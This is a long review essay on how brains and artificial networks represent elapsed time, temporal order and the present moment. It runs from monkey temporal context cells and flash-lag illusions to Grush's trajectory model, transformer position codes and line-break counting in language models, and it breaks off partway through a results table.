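*Neural population dynamics and temporal context cells in macaque medial parietal cortex* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to connecting neurons whose activity decays with memory. The researchers recorded 676 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys watched an eight-second video and then, immediately or 3.6 seconds later, saw two frames from it. They earned a reward for choosing the frame that had appeared earlier. One monkey was correct on 67.7% of trials and the other on 64.2%, compared with 50% by chance.

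The researchers classified 111 of the neurons as temporal context cells. When the video started, 63 of them became more active and 48 became less active. All responded within a second, then returned towards their usual firing rate over times ranging from almost zero to about 20 seconds. The longest estimates are extrapolations, since the video lasted only eight seconds.

A decoder used the activity of all the neurons recorded in a session to estimate how much of the video had passed. Its average error was 1.44 seconds for one monkey and 1.50 seconds for the other, compared with 2.66 seconds by chance. It was most accurate near the start of the video but still did better than chance when the researchers excluded the early part.

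The monkeys also judged order better in sessions with more accurate decoding, but the correlation was only 0.26, so decoding accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance between sessions. The monkeys might have had both clearer neural responses and better memory in sessions when they were more attentive, without using the time signal to judge order.

On correct trials, activity during the judgement was also more similar to activity during the video. Zuo and colleagues interpret this as a partial return of the earlier state. But this comparison and the decoder both used all the recorded neurons, so neither result can be attributed specifically to the decaying neurons.

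The researchers also identified 461 neurons whose activity changed during the order judgement. Of the 111 temporal context cells, 78 were in this group, close to the 76 expected by chance. These cells were therefore no more likely than other neurons to take part in the judgement.

Another possible explanation is that the monkeys learned to recognise some of the rewarded frames, since the same videos were repeated over three days and the correct choice was always the fifth or the ninety-fifth frame, depending on the delay. However, the researchers cite earlier behavioural work suggesting that macaques search through their memory of the video instead of responding by rote.

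Zuo and colleagues state that decoding time from neurons' activity is not enough to show that the neurons represent temporal context. They did not alter the neurons' activity, so they could not test whether the monkeys needed that activity to remember the order. A third monkey served as a control for eye movements, which explained only a small part of the activity during the judgement.

### When decodable time is a side effect

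Neural activity can carry information about time even when a task does not require timing. Bi and Zhou cite monkey experiments of this kind in which more than 75% of the variation in activity depended on time. They trained networks on similar tasks to find out why. Time-dependent activity was stronger when the delay was always the same length than when it varied. A fixed delay lets a network or an animal predict when the next stimulus will come and prepare for it.

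Training on a timing task also strengthened time signals in a task that didn't require them. Making the responses to different stimuli more alike had the same effect, because less of the activity then depended on which stimulus had appeared. A monkey's time signal could therefore reflect anticipation, earlier learning or the way its neurons respond to stimuli.

Interventions provide better evidence. When Zhou and colleagues deleted units from networks that received a continuous signal, removing inhibitory units with scaled activity did the most damage. In networks that received brief cues, no single type of unit was clearly the most important. Howard cites a 2016 experiment in which Soares and colleagues used light to activate or suppress dopamine neurons in animals. This changed how quickly time seemed to pass, as measured by the animals' judgements. The experiment shows that dopamine neurons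 can influence timing, but it doesn't identify which activity keeps track of elapsed time.

### Decay, paths or a pacemaker

The oldest of the main explanations is that a pacemaker sends out pulses and a counter adds them up. To reproduce an interval, an animal remembers the count and responds when a new count reaches it. Scalar expectancy theory, an influential model of animal timing, works this way.

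If the pulses come at random, the relative error of the count shrinks as the interval gets longer. A pacemaker that averages 10 pulses per second produces about 10 ± 3.2 pulses in one second, a relative error of 32%. In 100 seconds it produces about 1,000 ± 32, a relative error of 3%. People's relative errors often don't shrink. In an experiment that Howard describes, they were about the same for intervals of 8, 12 and 21 seconds.

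Timing errors that grow in proportion to elapsed time are consistent with pacemakers, leaky units and activity sequences. A pacemaker can produce them if its speed varies from trial to trial, because a clock that runs 10% fast is wrong by 10% at any duration. Leaky units with logarithmically spaced decay rates also become less precise in proportion to elapsed time. The sequences in Hardy and Buonomano's network became more variable with time too, although the network was not trained to do this.

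The dopamine experiment also fits all three accounts, because changing dopamine activity could alter the pacemaker's speed, the speed at which activity moves through state space, or the rate of decay. Even the scaling of activity in monkeys is compatible with decay if another signal speeds up or slows down all the units together.

The gerbil recordings are more informative. If every neuron simply followed one pacemaker's count, their activity would rise or fall along the same curve, differing only in size and starting level. Cao and colleagues instead found a continuous range of time constants, which is also evidence against networks that keep time with only a few. More complicated pacemaker models could still explain the data if each neuron responded to the count differently.

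The ramping activity that Cueva and colleagues found in monkeys does not contradict the decay account. Over one second, the activity of a neuron with a time constant of 5 seconds falls from 1 to 0.819. Halfway through, it is 0.905, compared with 0.909 on a straight line between the same endpoints. In a recording that short, a linear ramp would be hard to distinguish from exponential decay.

A population of decaying neurons also follows a path through state space, so evidence for decay can rule out only particular kinds of path. For example, the activity of the gerbil neurons mostly did not form a sequence of brief bumps.

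Howard also describes an experiment on rodents that had learned to expect a reward at a fixed time after a cue. The activity of neurons in the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, ramped up until the reward was due. When the researchers shortened the delay, the activity peaked for a while at both the old time and the new one. If the brain had gradually adjusted the speed of a single ramp, one peak would have moved between them. The two peaks suggest that the neurons had information about both possible times, unless the ramp switched between two speeds from trial to trial.

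A stronger test would be to silence only the neurons whose activity decays slowly. If animals tell time by comparing neurons with different decay rates, this should impair their timing of long intervals more than short ones. Slowing a pacemaker should instead distort all intervals by the same proportion.

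## How can a network mark what is happening now and what came before?

Every mechanism for tracking elapsed time relies on the present in some way, because working out how long ago a beep sounded means measuring back from the present. But a network can rely on the present without any state that represents it.

### Default, zero point and date

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold. It holds only the latest temperature reading, and it can only control the heating now. Since it never has to deal with earlier temperatures, it doesn't need a state that means "now". A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time works the same way.

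The philosopher John Perry made a similar point about place. In his example, the people of Z-land never travel or talk to anyone who lives elsewhere. When one of them says "It is raining", the others close their windows. The remark is about Z-land, but no part of it has to refer to Z-land, and none does, because these people have no use for information about rain anywhere else. Perry called the missing element an unarticulated constituent. *Temporal metaphysics in z-land* (Prosser, 2006) applies the idea to time. An event is past if it is earlier than some particular moment, but we leave that moment unstated and call the event "past" as if that were a property of the event alone.

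A network can also represent the present as the zero point of a timeline. In an input window, for example, the slot that holds a flash of light shows how many steps ago it occurred. The drawback is that every entry has to change at every step, even if nothing happens, because an event that was three steps ago is four steps ago at the next step. Windows, chains and decaying traces all make these changes automatically.

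A third option is to give each event a date. Suppose a network has a clock that ticks once per step, and it stores a beep with the reading 40 and a boop with the reading 43. When the clock reaches 45, the network can subtract to find that the beep was five steps ago and the boop two. One step later, only the clock has changed, and the stored dates are still correct. Without the clock, the network could still use the dates to order the sounds but could not determine whether either was happening now, as with Dennett and Kinsbourne's dated message about a missile launch.

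The philosopher Rick Grush, in *Space, time and objects*, similarly distinguishes objective time from what he calls behavioural time. The Second World War came after the First in objective time, regardless of when someone thinks about it. Behavioural time is relative to the present, as when a driver thinks that a traffic light is about to turn red. That thought can guide the driver even if they don't know how many milliseconds are left. Perception and action need behavioural time, which a network can get by using a timeline centred on the present or by comparing dates with a clock.

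### When the default fails

The default works only as long as everything in the network is about the present. Suppose a driving network has a unit that stands for a red light, and activity in that unit applies the brakes. If remembering a red light, or predicting one at the next junction, activates the unit in the same way as seeing one, the car will brake for lights that aren't there.

One solution is to keep the different kinds of information in different units. Elman's network kept the current input and a copy of its previous hidden state in separate units, which had separate connections to the hidden layer. Another solution is to add a unit that marks the red light as present by becoming active only while the camera is detecting it, and to make the brakes depend on both this unit and the red-light unit. Like other explicit representations, the added unit can be wrong, for example if a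 fault activates it while the network is remembering a red light.

In *The perceived present*, the psychologist Peter White (2020) proposes that the brain uses a marker of this kind. In his account, finished products of perception enter a large, very brief store, where each carries a marker that identifies it as "present". A product leaves the store and loses its marker after at most about 100 milliseconds without an update. If a photograph stays in view for half a second, the information that it is there can keep its marker throughout, because the brain keeps updating that information.

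White separates the "present" marker from markers for order and duration, which can stay attached to information after it has left the store. If two flashes occur 30 milliseconds apart, both are marked "present" for up to about 70 milliseconds, and the first is also marked as earlier than the second. White sees no contradiction in this, because one event can come before another without being over.

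White acknowledges that there is very little evidence for the store, perhaps because nobody has looked for it. It is also unclear what the marker adds. Everything in the store carries it and nothing outside does, so a later process could get the same information by checking where an item is held. Perceptions do need to be kept apart from memories, but storing them separately might be enough.

His proposal implies that a perceived "now" mixes information about different past moments. He puts the earliest visual perception that people can report at about 130 to 150 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. In studies he cites, brain activity distinguished friends' faces from strangers' after about 250 milliseconds, and fearful faces from neutral ones after 400 to 600. If the brain marks each result as present when it becomes available, someone who glances at a frightened friend may register the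 face and the fear at different times, both after a delay.

### Catching up with the present

According to *High Contrast Allows the Retina to Compute More Than Just Contrast*, the signal from a flash of light takes 30 to 100 milliseconds to reach the brain. In that time, a ball travelling at 10 metres per second moves 0.3 to 1 metre. If the brain placed the ball where the latest signal showed it, the ball would seem to be that far behind its true position. With White's minimum delay for a reportable perception, 130 to 150 milliseconds, the error would be 1.3 to 1.5 metres.

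A network that knows the ball's velocity v and its own delay d can correct for this:

current position ≈ last registered position + v × d.

If the signal shows the ball at 5 metres, the corrected position is 6 metres. The correction assumes that the ball's speed and direction haven't changed during the delay. If the ball hit a wall at 5.5 metres and bounced straight back at the same speed, it would be at 5 metres again, and the prediction would be wrong by a metre.

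This correction could also happen outside perception. A goalkeeper might see the ball a metre behind its true position and still save it, if the system that controls the arms has learned to aim ahead. Some researchers place the compensation in the planning of movements. *Visual prediction* (2008) argues that early vision compensates for delays too. Success at catching a ball is consistent with both views.

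Much of the debate has concerned the flash-lag effect, an illusion in which a light flashes exactly alongside a moving object, but most people see the object ahead of the flash. Metzger discovered the effect, according to *The Flash-Lag Effect as a Motion-Based Predictive Shift*, and researchers have also found it in monkeys. Hogendoorn (2020), in *Motion extrapolation in visual processing*, traces the modern debate to Nijhawan, who argued in 1994 that the visual system extrapolates the position of a moving object to make up for its delays. It cannot do this for a flash, which arrives without warning.

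The illusion has other possible explanations. Suppose an object moving at 10 degrees of visual angle per second appears 0.8 degrees ahead of the flash, which is where it will be 80 milliseconds later. Nijhawan would say the brain has added 80 milliseconds of predicted motion. But the brain might take 80 milliseconds longer to process a flash than a moving object. It might also average the object's position over the 160 milliseconds after the flash. Or, in an explanation called postdiction, it might use the motion after the flash to decide where the object was when the flash occurred.

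Researchers can test these explanations by making the object vanish at the moment of the flash. If the brain extrapolates, people should see the object past its last position, but the flash-lag effect disappears. The rival accounts explain this easily, since no later motion reaches the brain. *Motion Extrapolation in the Central Fovea* defends extrapolation by proposing that the sudden disappearance produces a strong signal that cancels the forward shift. That signal also takes time to arrive, so people should briefly see the object overshoot. The paper explains why they don't report this by appealing to backward masking, in which a later stimulus makes an earlier one hard to see. The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both allow later signals to change what someone reports about an earlier moment.

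Simulations show that networks can extrapolate motion without explicitly calculating velocity times delay. In *Integrated Mechanisms of Anticipation and Rate-of-Change Computations in Cortical Circuits*, two model networks processed smooth motion slightly ahead of sudden events. For speeds below 50 degrees per second, the resulting shift was proportional to the object's speed, as it is in people. But it was smaller than the shift people see, so these circuits could explain only part of the illusion.

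### Evidence from brain recordings

In *Position representations of moving objects align with real-time position*, Johnson, Blom and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in the brain. Twelve people watched a black disc that either flashed in one of 37 positions or moved smoothly through them at about 10 degrees per second, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained decoders to recognise the activity that followed a flash in each position, then used them to find when the same activity occurred as the moving disc passed through.

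The activity that normally appeared about 75 milliseconds after a flash peaked almost exactly when the moving disc reached the corresponding position. On average, it occurred 73 milliseconds earlier for the moving disc than for a flash. Faster processing alone cannot explain this, because signals take time to travel. The response must have begun before signals from that position could have arrived.

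Later stages of processing did not reduce the delay any further. The researchers estimated from a line fitted to their data that activity that normally appeared 150 milliseconds after a flash peaked about 80 milliseconds after the moving disc reached the position. The brain therefore seems to have represented several positions for the disc at once, with later stages further behind. The study does not show which position people saw, and it used only one speed, so it cannot show whether the brain adjusts its compensation to an object's speed.

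Nakayama, Sano and Motoyoshi (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of motion compression*, describe an illusion in which a moving object, surrounded by motion in the same direction, appears to stand still in a shifted position. A complete account of the flash-lag effect would have to explain how motion signals can shift the perceived position of an object that does not seem to move.

Prediction shifts the moment that the output describes from 100 milliseconds ago to the present, but it doesn't give the brain a state that means "now". A network that always outputs the ball's predicted current position still represents the present only by default, without a signal that marks it as the present.

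### Working out which came first

For order, a network has to compare two events, which it can do in at least four ways.

| Method | What the network compares | What can cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival times | Which signal reaches a comparison stage first | One route is slower than the other |
| Trace strength | Which trace has faded more | The events differed in strength |
| Time stamps | Clock readings stored with the events | The clocks disagree, or a stamp is added late |
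| Order detector | Whether a delayed copy of one signal meets the other | The gap is outside the detector's range |

A simple network can compare arrival times. Suppose a beep switches on one unit, a flash switches on another, and each unit blocks the other when active. The unit whose signal arrives first stays on, which gives later stages an explicit record of the order. But suppose sound takes 40 milliseconds to reach these units and light takes 80. If the beep comes 20 milliseconds after the flash, its signal still arrives 20 milliseconds before the flash's, so the network gets the order wrong.

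People seem to correct for such differences to some extent. White cites experiments in which people repeatedly heard a sound and saw a light a fixed interval apart, and gradually came to perceive them as simultaneous, even when the interval was 200 milliseconds or more. This correction helps when the nervous system introduces the gap, but it creates an error when the two events really happened at different times.

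Time stamps avoid the problem if each signal gets its stamp close to the senses, before the signals undergo different delays. The stamps also preserve the size of the gap between the signals, which the two competing units discard. But the network needs a clock that both senses can use, or two clocks that agree. If the clock for sound runs 50 milliseconds ahead of the clock for light, a beep that occurs 20 milliseconds before a flash gets a stamp 30 milliseconds later than the flash's stamp.

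An order detector, such as the motion detector in a fly's visual system, compares its signals early and turns the result into a state that can then travel at any speed. As in Efron's experiments, people may respond to a difference in order without recognising it as order. In White's example, Henning and Gaskell's listeners could distinguish the order of two brief sounds about 0.2 milliseconds apart because the sounds resembled different versions of a consonant. White thinks there is good evidence that people perceive order itself only when the gap is at least about 20 milliseconds. That limit does not measure how long the present lasts, since information about both events may stay available for much longer.

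A network must also be able to tell which of two remembered events came first. Buhusi, Oprisan and Buhusi (2018), in *Biological and Cognitive Frameworks for a Mental Timeline*, point out that models with a pacemaker store times as numbers, which already have an order. Other models store the pattern of neural activity present at the time, and nothing in two such patterns shows which came first. Buhusi and colleagues compare this to knowing that the trees were bare on one occasion and in leaf on another. Winter comes both before and after summer, so the trees alone don't show which occasion was earlier.

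They suggest that the brain gets the missing information from physical constraints, such as nerve signals normally travelling in only one direction along a fibre. A network could also learn it. If the same sequence of patterns follows every beep, a later stage can learn that one pattern occurs after about 200 milliseconds and another after 500. Only a stage with the right weights can then get the order from the patterns, and only within a sequence that doesn't repeat.

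### The rabbit on the arm

All four methods assume that the events are fixed and only their order is uncertain. But in some illusions, a later event seems to change an earlier one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* describes an experiment that Geldard and Sherrick published in 1972. They delivered five brief pulses to a person's wrist, five more between the wrist and the elbow, and five at the elbow. People felt evenly spaced taps moving up the arm rather than three clusters, as if a small rabbit were hopping along it, which gave the illusion its name, the cutaneous rabbit. The second pulse was at the wrist, but people felt it further up, even though their brains had no information yet that any pulses would follow elsewhere.

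Kolers and von Grünau reported a visual counterpart, colour phi, in 1976. A spot of one colour appeared for 150 milliseconds, and after a gap of 50 milliseconds, a spot of another colour appeared nearby for the same time. People saw a single spot move across and abruptly change colour partway. If the change seemed to come in the middle of the gap, that was 175 milliseconds after the start, 25 milliseconds before the second colour appeared.

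Both results can be explained without foresight. People gave their reports after all the stimuli had arrived, so their brains could have used the later ones to interpret the earlier ones. The postdiction account explains the flash-lag effect in the same way, and according to *On the potential role of lateral connectivity in retinal anticipation*, colour phi inspired that account. It is harder to explain what people experienced before the later stimuli arrived.

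### Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two answers. In the one they call Orwellian, an observer of colour phi experiences a red spot and then a green one, with nothing in between. The brain then replaces the memory of this with a memory of one moving spot, as the government in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* rewrites old newspapers. In the one they call Stalinesque, after Stalin's staged trials, the brain waits for the green spot, makes up the stages in between, and only then produces a conscious experience of the whole movement.

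It is hard to think of an experiment that would decide between the two accounts. Suppose observers have to press a button as soon as they see the red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect them to respond just as quickly whether or not a green spot follows. That seems to count against a delay, but a defender of the delay can reply that the brain started the button press unconsciously, before the experience began. Both accounts can also agree about which signals the brain processed, when, and what the observer said afterwards.

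Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no further fact makes one account right and the other wrong. In their view, both accounts wrongly assume that the brain has a finishing line, where contents become conscious in the order in which they arrive. Without one, the brain can register the green spot and then conclude that the colour had changed partway, at an earlier time. It doesn't have to produce a series of intermediate pictures and play them in order.

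One reply is that there may be a fact about what the observer experienced even if no experiment can reveal it. This challenges their claim about consciousness but not their claim about representation. A state can still represent a moment earlier than when the brain forms it.

Mellor holds that we perceive temporal order by having perceptions that occur in that order. Colour phi seems to contradict this, because people perceive the change to green as coming before the second, green flash, but the brain cannot represent that change until it has registered green. Mellor could keep his principle by saying that the brain waits and then produces the perceptions in the right order, but he would then have to accept the Stalinesque delay.

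Other researchers accept that a state's timing can differ from the time it represents but still believe in a definite moment of consciousness. White describes a proposal by Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski that the brain processes a stimulus unconsciously for about 400 milliseconds before a conscious perception emerges. The perception of a 50-millisecond stimulus need not last 50 milliseconds, because the brain has encoded the duration as a label. A 2022 review in Inference describes a later paper in which Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig argue from illusions of this kind that perception updates in separate steps, with delays of up to half a second. The long delays show that the brain can combine signals over that period, but they do not rule out an earlier experience that the person no longer remembers.

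Much of the dispute disappears for an artificial network, because a researcher can record every state and find out whether the network first represented the second tap at the wrist and later changed its location, or waited before giving it one. Dennett and Kinsbourne could accept either result, because they doubt only that there is a further fact about when the content became conscious.

### Grush's model: estimating the present

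Grush's trajectory estimation model gives a specific account of how such revisions could happen. It builds on the Kalman filter, which engineers use to estimate a system's state from unreliable measurements.

Grush explains the filter with a ship's navigators. They predict the ship's current position from their last estimate and its speed, then take bearings on landmarks and adjust the prediction:

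new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction).

The gain K, between 0 and 1, depends on how much they trust the measurement. K should be high in a storm with skilled navigators, because unpredictable currents make the prediction unreliable. It should be low on a calm sea with drunk navigators. Suppose the last estimate put the ship 10 kilometres from port and it travels 2 kilometres per step, so the prediction is 12 kilometres. If the bearings indicate 13 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 12.25.

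A Kalman filter estimates only the current state. At noon it estimates the state at noon, and a minute later it estimates the state at 12:01, so time passing in the model represents time passing in the world. In *Internal models and the construction of time*, Grush argues that representing time this way is neither necessary nor advisable.

He extends the method to estimate the future and the past. To estimate the future, the system repeats its prediction step without waiting for a measurement, which puts the ship at 14.25 kilometres one step from now. To revise its estimate of the past, it works backwards from the new estimate. If the ship is now at 12.25 kilometres and travels 2 per step, it was probably at 10.25 a step ago. The system combines this with its old estimate of 10, and if it weights the two equally, the revised estimate is 10.125. Engineers use the term smoothing for revising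 an estimate of an earlier time with a later measurement.

At every moment, then, the system holds a series of estimates that covers a short interval:

(state at t−l, …, state at t, …, state at t+k),

where t is the present, l is how far back the series reaches and k is how far ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grush thinks about 100 milliseconds in each direction is plausible. In steps of 50 milliseconds, the series would have five entries, for 100 and 50 milliseconds ago, now, and 50 and 100 milliseconds from now.

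This series is a timeline with the present at zero, so later stages can distinguish past, current and predicted states by their positions. A system that needs 100 milliseconds to move a hand could use the state predicted for 100 milliseconds ahead, while one that reports what is happening could use the current state.

### One revision, step by step

Grush applies the model to apparent motion, in which two separate flashes look like one moving spot. Suppose a spot flashes at point A at 0 milliseconds and another at point C at 100 milliseconds, with point B halfway between them. The table leaves out processing delays.

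| When the system makes the estimate | What it estimates for 0 ms | For 50 ms | For 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Spot at A | No spot | No spot |
| 50 ms | Spot at A | No spot | No spot |
| 100 ms | Spot at A | Spot at B | Spot at C |
| 150 ms | Outside the interval | Spot at B | Spot at C |

At 50 milliseconds, the system has detected nothing at B and estimates that no spot is there. After the second flash, at C, it changes its estimate for 50 milliseconds to "spot at B", because from experience it rates one moving object detected only intermittently as more likely than two separate flashes so close together. If the second flash had been above A instead, the system would have estimated an intermediate position above A.

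At 50 milliseconds, the system had no state that represented a spot at B. It formed its estimates for B and C together at 100 milliseconds, but the two entries represent B as earlier than C. The system therefore represented the order of the events without representing them one after the other, as Dennett and Kinsbourne thought a brain could.

Grush explains the cutaneous rabbit in the same way. The brain first places the second pulse at the wrist, then moves its estimated location up the arm when later pulses arrive. People report the revised location because they do not remember the original. This resembles the Orwellian account, except that the brain may briefly hold an estimate without the person experiencing it.

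The proposed 100 milliseconds may be too short for this explanation. In colour phi, the second spot appears only about 25 milliseconds after the apparent change of colour, so the revision fits well within the interval. But if the pulses on the arm come 50 milliseconds apart, the second pulse is 200 milliseconds old when the first pulse arrives at the next location, and an interval reaching back 100 milliseconds would not include it. Either the interval must be longer or some of the revision must happen in a later memory. Illusions that combine signals over half a second would be even harder for the model to explain.

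Representational momentum gives some support to the predictive half of the model. When people watch a moving object that suddenly stops, they tend to judge that it went further than it did, if its motion was predictable. Grush suggests that they are reporting an estimate from the leading end of the interval. But the flash-lag effect disappears when the moving object vanishes at the moment of the flash, which suggests that the brain can also discard a prediction. The model allows for both outcomes, since new evidence may or may not cancel an earlier estimate, but it would need a rule for when each occurs.

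*Perception in real-time* (2022) makes a very similar proposal, in which the brain represents a whole timeline at each moment, predicts ahead to compensate for delays and revises the past as signals arrive. Johnson and colleagues' results fit the predictive part. To test whether the brain also revises the past, researchers would need to find activity that represents a spot at B but appears only after the flash at C, and show that the brain treats this activity as information about the earlier time.

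Even that would not establish what people experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a philosopher could accept that the brain contains such a timeline and still think an experience of movement is itself spread out in time. Grush later limited what the timeline explains. He now thinks that over periods shorter than a few hundred milliseconds, we experience events only as earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and that we experience them as past, present or future only over longer periods. On this view, the model's estimates for 50 milliseconds ago and 50 milliseconds from now can make us experience one event as following another, but neither event seems past or future.

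## Do language models represent order, the current moment and the passage of time?

Language models such as Claude and GPT learn to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, a kind of network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Word order is defined by position in the text, so a transformer can represent which word came first without representing anything about clock time.

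### How a transformer gets order

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. Attention scores the other tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information from them.

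Attention takes a weighted average of vectors, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone does not capture order. Suppose the text is "beep boop." and the vectors are (1, 0) for "beep", (0, 1) for "boop" and (0, 0) for the full stop. With equal weights, the full stop's position receives (0.33, 0.33), the same as it would for "boop beep."

Most transformers therefore use position codes. One kind adds a vector for each token's position (first, second and so on) to the token's own vector. Another kind changes the attention scores. ALiBi, for example, subtracts from each score an amount proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The first kind gives each token a fixed position, like a date, while ALiBi measures back from the current token, which is always at zero.

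Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which hides later tokens from each position so that the model can't use the token it has to predict during training. The mask gives the model information about order even without position codes. In the example, after one layer with a mask, the first position holds (1, 0), because it can attend only to "beep". The second holds (0.5, 0.5) and the full stop still holds (0.33, 0.33). A second layer averages these three vectors and gives the full stop (0.61, 0.28). For "boop beep." it gives (0.28, 0.61), so the model can now distinguish the two orders. Without the mask, all three positions hold (0.33, 0.33) after the first layer, whatever the order.

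Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether models with up to 1.3 billion parameters learn token order without position codes. The largest model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.10 without position codes, 13.05 with learned ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. A probe could not find a token's position in the first layer of the model without codes, but by the middle layers it did about as well as on the model with learned codes. When the researchers shuffled the earlier tokens, the average prediction error of the model without codes rose from about 4 to about 11, which shows that it used their order. A model that fills in missing words and has no causal mask failed to learn without position codes, with a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 with codes.

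Haviv and colleagues suggested that the model infers how many tokens each position can attend to. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, proposed that position is encoded in the similarity between the vectors at nearby positions. The fourth position averages four tokens and the fifth averages the same four plus one more, so their vectors point in similar directions. If all the attention weights are equal and the token vectors are perpendicular, the similarity between positions m and n, with m the earlier, is √(m/n). That is 0.89 for positions 4 and 5, 0.82 for positions 4 and 6, and 0.995 for positions 100 and 101. Later positions are therefore harder to tell apart, which fits Haviv and colleagues' finding that their probe became less accurate further into a text.

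In small six-layer models, Zuo and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions also had the more similar vector. The rate was about 50% before the first attention layer, the level expected by chance, and at least 80% after it. In untrained models it was at least 97%, so the position information is present before training, as with the time cells in untrained recurrent networks. Chi and colleagues had earlier proposed that averaging over more tokens makes the vectors shorter, so that a vector's length indicates its position. In the trained models, length indicated position less reliably than similarity did.

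### Feedforward within a step, a loop between steps

To produce one token, a transformer passes activity through a fixed number of layers, with no loops. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer text, so the process as a whole does have a loop. Only the chosen token goes from the last layer back to the first, whereas Elman's recurrent network returned its whole hidden state to the next step.

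Transformers usually store the results of their earlier calculations, and later positions can attend to them. This saves computation, but the model could compute all of these results again from the text. The text so far is in effect an input window that grows at every step. The window's latest position is the present by default, because that is where the model predicts what comes next.

Nothing in this process decays between messages. Unless the text shows how long the user took to reply, the model receives the same input after a minute as after a week, so it cannot determine the delay, just as a feedforward network cannot count down when its inputs are identical blank frames.

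### Counting characters in a line

A language model can still keep track of distance within a text. Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when the next word will no longer fit. It can't see how much room is left on a line, as a person can, because it receives only a series of tokens, which vary in length and come without character counts.

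*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model usually predicted the breaks correctly by the third line.

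The researchers averaged the model's activity for each count of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages lie along a roughly helical curve, and six directions of activity capture 95% of the variation among them. The researchers also described the activity as a set of ten features, each active over a range of counts. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

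Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. The ranges also widen at higher counts, much as time cells that peak later stay active for longer. The features and the cells divide up a quantity in similar ways, but the model and the brain may compute it differently.

A single unit whose activity rose with each character would be a simpler code, but its activity would have to cover an enormous range to keep 150 counts distinguishable despite noise. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart without needing such a large range.

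The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. The count can be pictured as a pointer that turns 2 degrees for each character, and the line width as a second pointer on the same dial. At 42 characters the first pointer is at 84 degrees, and for a width of 50 the second is at 100. If the model turns the first pointer forward by 16 degrees, the two line up when 8 characters remain, and the same turn works for any width. If the model had only two single numbers to multiply, 42 and 50, the product would keep growing along the line, with no peak to mark the approaching end.

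Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar with several attention heads, attention mechanisms that run in parallel within a layer. Each head rotates the model's representation of the count by a different amount. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the heads' combined output gives a fairly precise estimate of how many remain. The model then compares this estimate with the length of the word it expects next.

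The attention heads that count the characters in a line each attend to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then shift to more recent ones. Together, they roughly multiply the number of tokens since the break by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The transformer makes a new estimate at every token by looking back at the text, whereas a recurrent network could add each new token's length to a running total.

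### Does the model use the count?

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions of activity that carry the count. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token should have been a line break, and changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the activity for 42 characters with the average activity for other counts. Changing only the six directions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

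The researchers also found that they could mislead the model by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, which made it less likely to break the line. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@". In records of changes to computer code, these symbols mark a place where it can make sense to start counting again. Most of the 180 two-character sequences the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

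The count explicitly represents the distance since an event, in this case the last line break. Later stages can read it directly, the model uses it to choose the next token, and it can be wrong. But it measures distance in characters, so it doesn't track elapsed time. Typing 42 characters at five per second takes 8.4 seconds, but the count is also 42 if someone pastes the line in at once or takes a day to write it.

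*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar code in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, which represents the count along a helix-like curve. Removing the three directions that carried the count made the model place line breaks much less accurately, while removing three random directions had little effect.

They then trained the model to bring its internal count closer to a perfect helix, without telling it where the line breaks should go. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. However, copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must have improved the model mainly through changes outside the helix.

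The code can appear quite suddenly during training. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer on artificial text with a fixed line width. The curve representing the character count formed at about the time the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count had no effect early in training, but did more damage as the curve took shape. This supports the idea that training shaped the code because the code helped with the task, which would give it a function in Dretske's sense.

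### Guessing time from the length of a text

Distance in a text can stand in for clock time if the text appears at a known speed. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation as

clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

They gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair had taken longer to generate. The prompt stated that the same chatbot had written both at a constant speed, so the longer answer was the correct choice. Other versions of the prompt included each answer's token count or time stamps. In some of these, the time stamps showed that the shorter answer had taken longer, which made it the correct choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

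| Model | Text only | With token counts | With time stamps | With contradictory time stamps | With contradictory time stamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
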